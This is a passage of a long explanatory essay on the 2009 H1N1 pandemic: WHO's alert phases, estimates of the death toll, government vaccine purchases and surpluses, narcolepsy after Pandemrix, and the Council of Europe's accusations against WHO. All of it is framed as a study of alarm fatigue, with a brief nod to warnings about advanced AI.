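# Alarm fatigue after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and whether warnings about advanced AI risk the same

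## What happened in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and what is alarm fatigue?

In the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States, and within weeks it had reached most parts of the world. Most people called it swine flu because its genes came from viruses that had circulated in pigs for years. On 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared a pandemic, the first in four decades. Most people who caught the virus recovered within a week without treatment. Some governments ended up with more vaccine than people wanted, and parliamentarians in Europe accused WHO of frightening people for nothing.

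The 2009 pandemic raised concern about *alarm fatigue*, a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings seemed false or exaggerated. An older name for this is the cry-wolf effect, after the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable. If the 2009 warnings had this effect, the public, health services and treasuries would be less inclined to prepare for a worse virus. Some people now fear the same for warnings about advanced artificial intelligence, especially those that include a specific year.

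### Who raises the alarm

The rules for raising an international alarm in 2009 came from the International Health Regulations (IHR), an agreement that binds 194 countries and whose current version had been in force only since June 2007. Under the IHR, every country keeps an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that must report any outbreak that might threaten other countries. WHO's Director-General can then declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (an international health emergency for short), but must first hear the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which is not binding. Countries face no penalty for ignoring WHO's recommendations. *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review of the pandemic by a panel of outside experts for WHO, called this the most important structural flaw in the IHR.

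Influenza also had its own alarm system. WHO had published pandemic plans since 1999, and by 2009 these divided the approach of a pandemic into six phases. Phases 1 to 3 covered animal viruses that caused at most occasional cases or small clusters in people. Phase 4 meant that a virus was spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant that it was causing such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6 meant that it had also caused them in a second region and a pandemic was under way.

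These steps all describe where the virus has spread, not how ill it makes people. Looking back after five years, Harvey Fineberg, the chair of the review panel, complained that sensible decisions about a response depend on both. His comments appear in *Fineberg*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's centre for infectious disease research.

### Plans for a deadlier virus

The omission had mattered less while planners were thinking of H5N1, an avian influenza virus. In 1997 it infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. From late 2003 it spread through wild and domestic birds, and by February 2011 WHO knew of about 500 human cases, about 60% of which were fatal. The true fatality rate was presumably lower, because mild infections seldom reach a laboratory, but nobody could say by how much. H5N1 rarely passed from one person to another, but planners feared that it would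 acquire that ability by mutating or by exchanging genes with a human strain.

A virus as deadly as H5N1 that spread as widely as a normal pandemic strain would have been catastrophic under almost any planning assumptions. Even a twentieth of H5N1's death rate would have matched that of the 1918 influenza, which killed 2–3% of those who caught it and 20 to 50 million people in all. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were milder, with fewer than one death in 500 cases and one to four million deaths each. But WHO's review panel observed that the prospect of another 1918 influenced the planning.

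When H1N1 appeared, 74% of countries had a pandemic plan, but the assumptions behind these plans suited H5N1 much better. Planners could assume that illness would be severe, and WHO had no consistent, understandable measure of severity when people began to question how severe H1N1 was. Planners also hoped for rapid containment, which meant stopping the first outbreak within about three weeks using antiviral drugs, isolation and quarantine. WHO held three million courses of the antiviral oseltamivir for this purpose. Containment might have worked against a virus that barely spread between people, but it had no chance against H1N1, which crossed several borders in days.

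The public had the same expectations. One page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition required only spread. Someone who had followed the news about bird flu for five years would naturally associate the word "pandemic" with mass death.

### From La Gloria to phase 6

Small outbreaks of influenza-like illness appeared across Mexico in February and March 2009, near the end of the usual flu season. The outbreak that drew attention was in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in Veracruz, where 444 of about 2,600 people had fallen ill by 6 April. WHO's regional office enquired on 12 April, and Mexico replied that the event might be an international emergency. Meanwhile, two children in neighbouring counties of southern California had fallen ill with an unidentified influenza. In mid-April the US Centers for Disease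 Control and Prevention (CDC) found that both had the same new virus, and on 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States matched it to samples from Mexico. By 24 April Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most unconfirmed, and 59 deaths.

The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 25 April. Its members agreed that an international health emergency was under way, but they wanted to know more about the virus before moving the alert above phase 3. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared the emergency the same day, the first under the new rules. On 27 April the committee advised raising the alert to phase 4 and judged that containment was already impossible. Two days later, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, Chan raised it to phase 5 and told the press that "it really is all of humanity that is under threat during a pandemic".

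By 11 May WHO had posted a calmer assessment, reporting that the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people outside Mexico, where the outbreak was still poorly understood. But WHO's pandemic phases tracked geographic spread, and the virus kept spreading. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, the Emergency Committee agreed unanimously and Chan declared phase 6, the highest phase. She added that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days. UN News reported in *Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic* (2009) that Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, called the step a statement about geographic spread and "not in itself a cause for alarm". Raising the alert to its highest level while advising people not to be alarmed was an unpromising way to communicate the risk. WHO officials recognised the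 difficulty and said repeatedly that spread and severity were different things, but it is unclear how many people understood this.

Most deaths in the southern hemisphere came in its winter, in July and August. In the north the large wave came in the autumn. The American epidemic peaked in October and November, according to CIDRAP, and vaccine arrived too late to prevent many of the deaths in 2009. On 10 August 2010 Chan announced that the virus had "largely run its course", according to *WHO Declares H1N1 Pandemic Over, Urges Continued Influenza Vigilance* (2010), from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. She attributed part of the outcome to "pure good luck", since the virus had not mutated into a more lethal form and widespread resistance to oseltamivir had not developed.

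### Counting the dead

By 1 August 2010, countries had reported 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths from H1N1. WHO (2010) noted that this figure was too low because many people who die of influenza are never tested. CDC (2012) explained that the count missed patients who died where nobody took a sample or after the virus was no longer detectable. Influenza also often kills indirectly, by leading to a bacterial infection or worsening a chronic illness, and the death certificate may then not mention influenza.

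Epidemiologists therefore estimate the toll. In *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*, Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012) multiplied the share of people who fell ill in 12 countries by the share of the ill who died in five rich ones, for each age group. They then scaled the result up for regions where lung infections in general kill more people. This gave 201,200 respiratory deaths in the first twelve months. Adding 83,300 deaths from heart and circulatory disease brought the total to 284,500, usually quoted as 284,000. The range, 151,700 to 575,400, is wide because about half of the estimated deaths were in Africa and South-East Asia, and there were no case fatality figures from those regions.

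*Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013), by a second team, used firmer data, the actual death records for 2009. The team measured how much deaths rose and fell with detections of the virus in 20 countries, then projected the results to the rest of the world using indicators such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 deaths worldwide. This range excludes heart deaths and all deaths after December 2009, so the two teams disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

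Either estimate refutes the popular argument that the 2009 pandemic killed far fewer people than seasonal influenza does in a year. That argument compares 18,449 deaths, a count based on positive tests, with the 250,000 to 500,000 that WHO attributes to seasonal influenza each year. The seasonal figure is a statistical estimate, and *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* warned against comparing the two. Simonsen and colleagues applied one method to both the pandemic and seasonal influenza, and estimated 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths in an average season before the pandemic. By number of deaths, 2009 was roughly an ordinary influenza year.

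People who died in the pandemic tended to be younger than those who die of seasonal influenza. Between 62% and 85% were under 65, compared with 19% in seasonal influenza. CDC reported that the deaths resulted in three times as many years of life lost as the same number would in a typical season. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* gives figures for the Netherlands, where the epidemic was light. The pandemic killed about 612 people there, less than a third of the seasonal average of 1,956, but the years of life lost were close to those of a normal season (15,845 against 17,908). Among children under five there were 77 deaths, compared with 16 in a usual season.

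The most likely reason is that many older people had already been exposed to a similar virus. H1N1 viruses descended from the 1918 strain circulated in people until 1957, and their surface proteins resembled those of the 2009 virus. In the United States, 34% of people born before 1950 had antibodies that worked against the new virus, compared with only 4% of those born after 1980, according to figures cited in *Serologic Status for Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Virus, Taiwan*. *Searching for Sharp Drops in the Incidence of Pandemic A/H1N1 Influenza* gives a range of around 20–30% for people over 60 in most of the places it covers. But earlier exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. A Japanese study found almost no such antibodies in blood donors born after 1920, and some protection in a third of older people seems too little to explain such a steep difference. Other kinds of immunity, which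 these blood tests do not measure, may also have helped protect older people.

The burden also varied widely by place. Simonsen and colleagues estimated about 5 respiratory deaths per 100,000 people in Mexico and Argentina, and about 0.3 in France, Germany and Spain. Early reports from Mexico had suggested a pandemic at least as bad as that of 1957, and for parts of Latin America the alarm was not far wrong. Europeans who later spoke of a false alarm were describing their own experience fairly accurately. In the context of alarm fatigue, false alarms include warnings of a harm that arrives but proves much milder than people feared. WHO's declaration was correct about spread, but people who had heard it as a forecast of another 1918 had reason to feel misled, whatever officials had said about severity.

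### Alarm fatigue and where it could act

The term "alarm fatigue" comes from hospital wards, where bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a set limit. Staff and manufacturers choose cautious limits because a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal, while an unnecessary alarm only sends a nurse on a short walk. As a result, a large share of alarms call for no action. After enough of these, nurses respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarm off, and they sometimes miss a real emergency.

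Alarm fatigue can develop even when everyone acts reasonably. People have good reason to discount a signal that is nearly always wrong, and those who set the alarm have good reason to choose a cautious limit. Suppose that ignoring a real alarm does a hundred times as much harm as acting on an alarm. If acting prevents the loss, it is worth acting whenever the chance of real trouble exceeds one in a hundred, and alarms near that threshold will nearly all be false. Public health officials reason in much the same way. Many governments told WHO's review panel that it is better to err on the side of safety under uncertainty.

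Pandemic warnings resemble hospital alarms only loosely, however. A nurse may hear dozens of alarms in a shift and can usually find out within a minute whether each was real. Influenza pandemics are much rarer. The last one before 2009 began in 1968, and by the time of the next warning the disease, the officials and much of the audience may have changed. A single memorable disappointment might be enough to make people distrust later warnings, or its effect might fade within a year or two. Alarm fatigue after 2009 is therefore a hypothesis, and evidence from hospitals cannot confirm it.

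The hypothesis is several hypotheses, because a backlash could cause harm in different places, most obviously among the public. People who felt misled in 2009 might refuse the next vaccine or ignore advice to stay at home. To show this, researchers would ideally follow the same people's beliefs and behaviour from one warning to the next. Low vaccine uptake is not enough evidence, since people who believe the warnings about a virus may still refuse the vaccine because they fear side effects.

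Officials could become more hesitant to raise an alarm even if the public remained willing to respond to one. A Director-General or health minister who has sat through a hostile inquiry may wait for more certainty the next time. The relevant evidence is what officials knew, when they knew it, when they spoke, and what reasons they later gave. A late declaration proves little by itself, because worries about trade, pressure from governments and differences between diseases can also cause delay.

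Preparedness also depends on continued funding, because stockpiled drugs expire and trained staff leave. A finance ministry can cut that funding without anyone having changed their mind about pandemics. Budgets and stock records would show a cut but not establish its cause, since the 2008 financial crisis had already strained many treasuries before any vaccine went unused. Evidence that one of these groups has avoided alarm fatigue also doesn't show that the others have. For example, citizens may still trust their doctors while the minister who ordered the unused vaccine decides never to place such an order again.

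## Did governments buy too much vaccine, given what they knew in 2009?

France ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine and used about six million. The United Kingdom ordered two doses for every resident and ended up with tens of millions to spare. Ministers placed their main orders between May and July 2009, before anyone knew how the pandemic would turn out, so these surpluses don't show whether the orders were reasonable at the time, though they made the charge of waste easy to believe. A reasonable purchase can prove unnecessary, as most insurance does, but a purchase can be careless if the buyer orders more than people would ever use or signs a contract with no way out.

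### How a sleeping contract worked

A vaccine against a new influenza strain takes four to six months to produce once a laboratory has isolated the virus. Few companies can make it in quantity, and in a pandemic every government wants it at once. So after the H5N1 scare, several European governments signed "sleeping contracts", advance vaccine orders that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France signed its first in 2005, and the United Kingdom signed two in July 2007, with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the UK's four health ministers, gives the fullest account of the British contracts.

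From 2004 the European medicines regulator allowed companies to test and license a "mock-up" vaccine, made with a strain that people had not met before, such as H5N1, and to swap in the real pandemic strain when it appeared. A government then reserved a share of the company's future output. Nothing more happened until WHO declared phase 6, when the company switched its production to the pandemic vaccine and the government said how many doses it wanted. The British contracts allowed anything from 30 million to 132 million doses. The upper figure covered two doses for everyone, plus wastage, because scientists advised until October 2009 that people would need two.

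Phase 6 described only how far a virus had spread, so a mild virus could trigger these contracts as easily as a deadly one, which was a large part of the critics' case. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, argued that WHO's declaration had set the national vaccination campaigns in motion. That fairly describes the timing, but it doesn't explain the quantities. After the declaration, British officials gave ministers options ranging from 132 million doses to none. France never moved to phase 6 of its own national plan, as Milon (2011) noted in *Rapport d'information*, a report for the French Senate. It activated its contracts anyway, and a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, cites WHO's phases 5 and 6 as the justification. WHO's alarm gave governments access to vaccine and a reason to buy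 it, but they decided how much to buy.

The terms favoured the sellers. According to Flynn, some companies pressed governments to activate their contracts after very little reflection, arguing that supply was first come, first served, and tried to pass the main responsibility for side effects to the state. A French Senate inquiry blamed manufacturers for the conditions they had imposed on the state's purchasing agency, according to the Paris hospital group AP-HP's summary, *Rapport d'information du Sénat relatif à la grippe A*. The companies had some reason to resist liability, since they were about to supply a new product to millions of people before rare side effects could show up. They also had a strong bargaining position, as only two firms that could meet the UK's conditions remained at the end of its tender. Neither original UK contract had a break clause, which would have let the government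 stop deliveries it no longer needed.

### France, the United Kingdom and Poland

France had planned for H5N1. Its public health institute had simulated a pandemic with 9 to 21 million people ill and 91,000 to 210,000 dead. But according to Milon, the contracts France signed in 2005 did little to secure its vaccine supply as it had hoped. The prime minister decided how many doses to buy in 2009 on a proposal from the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. France ordered 94 million doses, almost one and a half per resident. Sanofi Pasteur was to supply 28 million at €6.25 each and Novartis 16 million at €9.34, with most of the remaining 50 million coming from GSK.

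In January 2010 France moved to cancel 50 million doses. The manufacturers agreed to accept 16% of the price of those doses as compensation, according to *Bachelot présente la note* (Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, 2010). That came to €48.5 million, or about €1 a dose, which implies that the cancellation saved France roughly €250 million. France bought the other 44 million doses at an average price of €7.20. Those doses and the compensation cost €365 million before tax, according to French Court of Auditors figures in *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins* (Le Quotidien du Médecin).

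About 5.7 million people were vaccinated, so the vaccine cost about €64 per person. Other counts range from 5.4 to about 6 million, which would change that figure by only a few euros. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes* reports that the Court's wider total, which includes the cost of running the campaign, was €662.6 million, or €110 per person. Bachelot had put the total at no more than €510 million. The Court found a "major disproportion" between the effort and the number of people it reached, a finding that Le Fur, a member of parliament, quoted to the health minister in *Question écrite n° 104313*. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ÉPRUS détruit ses derniers stocks* reports that the state had incinerated 19.4 million doses by the end of 2011. The incineration cost about €70,000.

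British ministers acted earlier. On 8 May 2009 their scientific advisory group recommended ordering vaccine without waiting to learn more about the virus. On 11 May ministers agreed to buy enough for 45% of the population, and three days later the health secretary, Alan Johnson, told Parliament that the aim was to cover everyone. Ministers reviewed the decision on 17 June, after WHO declared a pandemic, and confirmed it. Nine days later the government signed for 132 million doses. At the end of July it ordered another 30 million from GSK as a precaution, because the vaccine strain was giving low yields.

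Baxter accepted a break clause when the government placed the 2009 order, but GSK refused one. The government used the Baxter clause on 23 December but had to negotiate with GSK, which agreed in April 2010 to deliver just under 35 million of the 90 million doses on order. More than 30 million doses were probably still left over, according to the BBC's *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'*. In England, people in the priority groups had received about 4.88 million doses, and just over 20 million were still in storage, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. Britain has no equivalent of the French €64 figure because Hine combines the cost of vaccines with that of antivirals and other items. The £1.2 billion in the newspaper's headline is the total cost, including £655 million for preparedness, some of which paid for stocks that could be used in a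 later pandemic.

Poland bought almost no vaccine. Its pandemic committee had identified two million people at high risk, and the government had set money aside for them, but the health minister, Ewa Kopacz, rejected the manufacturers' conditions. They would sell only to the government, wanted it to take full responsibility for side effects, and asked up to two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine. When Kopacz explained this to the Council of Europe's parliamentarians in March 2010, her decision looked like excellent judgement. But her main objections were price and liability, neither of which indicates how dangerous a virus will be. In a severe pandemic, Poland would have had little vaccine and would have had to wait behind other countries for more.

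### Why so much was left over

France's 94 million doses were enough to give 47 million people, nearly three-quarters of the population, two doses each. In the autumn, trials showed that one dose was enough for most people, so 64 million doses would have covered every resident. About 30 million doses were therefore surplus before anyone had refused the vaccine. Only six million were used, so low demand accounts for the other 58 million or so unused doses.

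People had several reasons not to get vaccinated. Most cases were visibly mild, many people worried about side effects, and the French campaign relied on special vaccination centres. Of the 5.4 million vaccinated people counted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *En chiffres*, nearly 4.2 million had gone to a centre, while doctors in private practice had vaccinated only 16,385. But demand was also low in the UK, where family doctors gave most of the injections. Flynn reports that by December 2009 only about 10% of the population had been vaccinated in Germany, Italy, Ireland, France and the UK.

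Governments could have foreseen some of this. Ordering two doses per resident makes sense only if nearly every resident will get vaccinated. The UK had a standing group of behavioural scientists for pandemics, but Hine found that officials never asked it how many people were likely to accept the vaccine. In August ministers hoped that 75% of the 13 million people in the priority groups would agree to be vaccinated. At two doses each, those people would have needed fewer than 20 million doses.

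Hine also found that ministers chose to cover everyone before officials had set out the full range of options. The 45% alternative came from October 2007 advice on an H5N1 stockpile, and nobody had reconsidered it for the new virus. But Hine declined to criticise the decision. Ministers had said that, with so little known about the virus, full coverage was the only choice they felt comfortable making. Some interviewees argued that a smaller order would have sufficed and that the government could have bought more later. Hine replied that this ignored the pressure there would have been for vaccine if the virus had become severe. That seems right, since a later order would have been filled after earlier ones.

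The manufacturers did well from the pandemic, though probably less well than the critics believed. Flynn cited a JP Morgan estimate that H1N1 vaccine would bring them profits of $7–10 billion. At the average French price of about $10 a dose, that would have required selling 700 million to a billion doses with no production costs, so the figure looks more like an estimate of sales. Flynn also cited Sanofi-Aventis's net profit of €7.8 billion, but that was for the whole company, and it had risen by only about €0.8 billion in a record year for its influenza vaccines.

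### Were 65,000 deaths ever a forecast?

The most damaging British number in Flynn's report is 65,000. Flynn wrote that the Department of Health had announced that about 65,000 deaths "were to be expected" and then cut the number to 1,000 at the beginning of 2010. But according to Hine, 65,000 was a worst-case figure, meant to help hospitals and local councils plan for how much they should be able to cope with, and the government revised it twice in 2009.

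| Date | Assumptions | Worst-case deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 plan | 50% of people fall ill and 2.5% of them die | 750,000 |
| 16 July 2009 | 30% fall ill and up to 0.35% of them die | 65,000 |
| 3 September 2009 | 30% fall ill and up to 0.1% of them die | 19,000 |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% fall ill | 1,000 further deaths |

By 18 March 2010 the UK had recorded 457 deaths. Flynn was therefore wrong about what the number meant and when it fell. Flynn also wrote that fewer than 5,000 people had been registered as catching the disease by January 2010, but laboratories had already confirmed 6,929 cases by 2 July 2009. Routine testing stopped then, so later counts of confirmed cases are a poor measure of how many people fell ill. Flynn's main French figures do match those of the Court of Auditors.

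The misunderstanding was not entirely Flynn's fault. England's chief medical officer told journalists that the figures were not predictions, but many people still thought the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. The figures' official name, "reasonable worst case", added to the confusion. Planners had taken a pessimistic value for each quantity and multiplied these values together, which gave a much less likely outcome than the word "reasonable" suggests. The government's modellers were also producing actual forecasts, which became very accurate once there was enough data from the first wave, but the government never used them in public.

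The figure of 65,000 also cannot explain the size of the British order, because the government signed for 132 million doses on 26 June, three weeks before it published that figure.

### When is it worth buying?

The reasoning behind cautious hospital alarms also gives a rule for buying vaccine. Let *p* be the probability that the pandemic turns out to be severe, *L* the loss that the vaccine would avert if it did, and *C* the cost of the vaccine. Buying is worthwhile if

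*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Assume that the vaccine cost €365 million, France's figure, and that vaccination would avert a loss of €20 billion in a severe pandemic, a number chosen only for illustration. A government should then have bought the vaccine if it saw more than a 365 / 20,000, or about 1.8%, chance of a severe pandemic.

The €20 billion figure is invented, but it isn't extravagant. The British business case used a value of £1.6 million (then about €1.8 million) for each life saved. At that value, €20 billion corresponds to about 11,000 lives, or about an eighth of the deaths in the more optimistic French simulation for H5N1. In late spring 2009, the chance of a severe pandemic was much higher than one in fifty. On 19 May, the UK's scientific advisers thought the fatality rate was probably near the lower end of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%. Even a rate of 0.2%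 would have meant more than 35,000 British deaths if 30% of the population had fallen ill.

The last doses were harder to justify than the first. Suppose that France had bought its 94 million doses in two halves, each costing about €340 million at €7.20 a dose. The first half would go to the people most at risk, so assume it would avert €15 billion of the €20 billion loss, leaving €5 billion for the second. The threshold is then 2.3% for the first half and 6.8% for the second. If the vaccine arrives after half of the harm has happened, both thresholds double. The case for buying some vaccine in June 2009 was therefore very strong, while the case for covering everyone depended on how seriously ministers took the danger and how many people they expected to accept vaccination.

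Hine took a similar view of the principle but a more favourable view of the quantity. Hine concluded that the economic case for the British programme was strong but depended heavily on how many deaths vaccine would prevent in a severe outbreak. Several interviewees compared the purchase to an insurance policy, and Hine agreed. The comparison is apt, but a government buying vaccine, like a person insuring a house, still has to ask how much cover it needs and whether it can cancel.

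### When should the orders have changed?

Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, said in remarks quoted by Flynn that moving to phase 6 so early had been unnecessary in hindsight, and that over the summer WHO had missed signs from the southern hemisphere, where it was winter, that the virus was mild. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's special adviser on pandemic influenza, defended the response before the same parliamentarians. He argued that officials had to make urgent decisions under great uncertainty, and that a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine was preferable to a severe one with too little.

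Fukuda makes a good argument for placing a large order in June. Governments could not have based that order on the southern winter, because most of that winter's deaths came after the UK had signed its contracts and France had begun ordering. But his argument doesn't help determine how much vaccine is ample or when to stop taking deliveries. Stöhr's criticism applies better to the months after June.

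By early September, British planners had cut their worst-case estimate by more than two-thirds. On 8 October, the UK's vaccination committee advised that a single dose of GSK's vaccine would generally be enough for anyone aged ten or over, which roughly halved the amount needed. Two weeks later, the worst-case estimate fell to 1,000 further deaths. Yet the government did not use the break clause in its Baxter contract until 23 December or suspend GSK's deliveries until mid-January. France also waited until January.

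Governments had some reasons for the delay. Vaccine was still scarce in October, and it would have been strange to cancel orders while pregnant women were waiting for an injection. The virus might also have mutated, and as late as January 2010 Fukuda warned that Europe could see another large wave. Several people told Hine that it had been difficult to switch from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Still, governments could have started negotiating two or three months sooner over the doses due in the new year, since those were separate from the doses needed in October. It is unknown whether GSK would have given better terms.

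Better data might have allowed an earlier decision. Modellers knew how many people had died but not how many had been infected, since many infections caused few symptoms or none. Without that number they could not calculate how deadly the virus was. Blood surveys of the general population would have helped, and Hine recommended exploring them, along with contracts that left the final quantity open. A break clause lets a government order for the worst case in June and cut the order in October, though the buyer normally pays the costs that the supplier has already incurred. The lack of a break clause is a stronger criticism of the British purchase than its original size, because ministers knew in 2007 that they could not predict how severe the next pandemic would be.

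### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

Nobody's calculations included the risk of narcolepsy. In August 2010, a month after Hine's review came out, doctors in Sweden and Finland warned of cases in children and teenagers who had received Pandemrix, GSK's vaccine. Narcolepsy is a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep uncontrollably during the day, and many also lose muscle control when they laugh or are startled.

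Researchers at Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare reported in 2012 that narcolepsy was almost 13 times as common among vaccinated 4- to 19-year-olds as among unvaccinated ones. They estimated one additional case for every 16,000 people vaccinated in that age group. In England, a team led by the Health Protection Agency found in 2013 that vaccination raised the odds of narcolepsy about 14-fold in children and teenagers, with one additional case for every 52,000 to 57,500 doses. Publicity may have inflated these estimates somewhat because vaccinated children were diagnosed sooner, but it is unlikely to explain increases this large.

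No trial before the launch could realistically have found the narcolepsy risk. Even at the Finnish rate, the expected number of cases in a trial of 5,000 children would have been one third. Hine had referred to "unfounded concerns" about the vaccine's safety among health workers, which was a reasonable description of the evidence in July 2010 but looked bad within weeks. Flynn had repeated critics' complaints about limited testing in children, but neither Flynn nor those critics had predicted narcolepsy.

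If a country vaccinated five million children and teenagers at the Finnish risk, about 310 would develop narcolepsy. Valuing each case at €1 million, again only for illustration, would add €310 million to the cost and raise the decision rule's threshold from 1.8% to about 3.4%. Buying vaccine in June 2009 would still have been justified, but the case for giving it to healthy teenagers in December would have been weaker, because the danger from the virus had shrunk and the wave was passing. The clause that Kopacz had refused to sign also became important, because a state that had accepted liability for side effects was now responsible for the narcolepsy cases.

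## What was WHO accused of, and what did the inquiries find?

Governments decided how much vaccine to buy, but by the winter of 2009–10 many critics were attacking WHO. Some said that WHO had exaggerated a mild influenza, or even invented a pandemic, so that drug companies could sell vaccines and antivirals. If WHO had lied for money, ignoring its next warning would be prudent, and "alarm fatigue" would be the wrong name for that response.

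### From a motion to a resolution

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and epidemiologist, brought the accusation into politics near the end of his time in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The Council is a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, and had 47 member countries at the time. Its Assembly can pass resolutions that embarrass WHO, but they do not bind it.

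On 18 December 2009 Wodarg and 13 other members tabled *Faked Pandemics* (Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues, 2009), a motion calling for investigations. It was three short paragraphs long and cited no evidence. It asserted as fact that drug companies had "influenced scientists and official agencies" to alarm governments, and had needlessly exposed millions of healthy people to poorly tested vaccines. Paul Flynn, the British MP whom the Assembly's health committee then appointed to write its report, had signed the motion, so he had endorsed the most serious charge before investigating it.

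The committee held hearings in January and March 2010. Abeysinghe (2015) recounts in *Contestation and the Council of Europe*, a sociological study of the dispute, that the critics questioned more than WHO's motives. Ulrich Keil, an epidemiologist from Münster, said that the virus had been known for decades. Tom Jefferson of the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, said that only 7–15% of people with flu symptoms have influenza. He argued that health agencies were therefore counting many other infections as flu, and that even a perfect vaccine could prevent only a small part of flu-like illness.

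Jefferson was right that many viruses cause the same symptoms, but the share due to influenza varies widely by season and place. In written answers that Flynn published, WHO cited data from some places where up to 70% of patients with such symptoms had the pandemic virus. Keil's claim was weaker. Many older people did have some protection, but nobody had found this combination of genes in a virus that infected people before, and antibodies against the H1N1 strains then circulating did not recognise it.

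Flynn's committee adopted the report on 4 June. At a press conference that day, Flynn said "this was a pandemic that never really was", according to Declan Butler's news article *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*. On 24 June the Assembly endorsed the report by 60 votes to 1, with one abstention. The opponent and the abstainer were both French, according to CIDRAP News in *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response* (2010).

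The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Resolution 1749, 2010), that was more careful than Wodarg's motion. Members wrote only of the "possible influence" of the drug industry. They criticized WHO more firmly for its secrecy, for denying that it had changed the definition of a pandemic, and for not revising its assessment when the virus proved mild. They also blamed European and national health authorities, and they asked member states to ensure stable funding for WHO, which suggests they did not believe it was corrupt.

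### The changed definition

Wodarg told the January hearing that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had changed what the word meant. Flynn's report reproduces the evidence, two versions of a WHO web page. The earlier version included the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, less than six weeks before declaring the pandemic, WHO replaced that wording with a description of pandemics as "either mild or severe in the illness and death they cause". A WHO spokeswoman said the old wording had been an error, but this did little to calm critics.

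The web page was a description for general readers. WHO uses the phases in its planning documents to decide whether a pandemic has begun, and those phases had a different history.

| WHO text | What it required or described |
|---|---|
| 1999 plan | Spread to several countries, with serious illness and death likely in at least one part of the population |
| 2005 plan | For the pandemic phase, sustained spread in the general population; severity could help to decide between phases 3, 4 and 5 |
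| 2009 guidance | For phase 6, sustained outbreaks in two WHO regions; the note about severity is gone |
| Web page before 4 May 2009 | Worldwide epidemics with enormous numbers of deaths |
| Web page after 4 May 2009 | Pandemics that may be mild or severe |

WHO had therefore reduced the role of severity over ten years. The last step was awkwardly timed, because WHO published the 2009 guidance in April, as H1N1 was spreading. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, said in a letter to the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, that experts had finished the guidance in February, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the new virus. Mara's *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (2010) reproduces the letter in full.

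Wodarg's conclusion still doesn't follow. Under the 2005 plan, phase 6 already depended only on spread, so WHO could have declared the pandemic without revising it. Even the 1999 wording would probably have allowed the declaration, since the virus was causing serious illness and death among young adults. The revision removed an optional consideration from the earlier phases and had no visible effect on the decision of 11 June.

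WHO defended itself badly, however. In its written answers to Flynn, it quoted the 1999 sentence about serious illness and death, then stated that severity had not been a requirement. Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, who advise organisations on how to communicate risk, explain in *The “Fake Pandemic” Charge Goes Mainstream and WHO’s Credibility Nosedives* (2010) how the two sides talked past each other for months. They note that WHO never changed the general meaning of "pandemic", a worldwide epidemic of any disease, but did change its definitions of the influenza phases. Critics accused WHO of changing the general meaning and cited the phase changes as proof. WHO denied changing the general meaning and avoided discussing the phases. Sandman and Lanard call its answers legalistic, and they think these true but misleading statements made WHO look like a liar.

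WHO's review panel, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, later found that the web page was changed after a routine check. WHO's web manager had noticed that the page used "pandemic" and "H5N1 pandemic" interchangeably, and staff corrected the text without noting or explaining the change. The panel concluded that this had invited suspicion of a secret change in the definition, and that WHO's reluctance to admit its part in the confusion had made the suspicion worse.

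### Advisers with drug company money

On the day Flynn's committee adopted its report, the *BMJ* published a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, Cohen and Carter (2010) examined guidelines on vaccines and antivirals that WHO had issued in 2004. Three scientists who had each written an annex to the guidelines had received money from companies that made these products.

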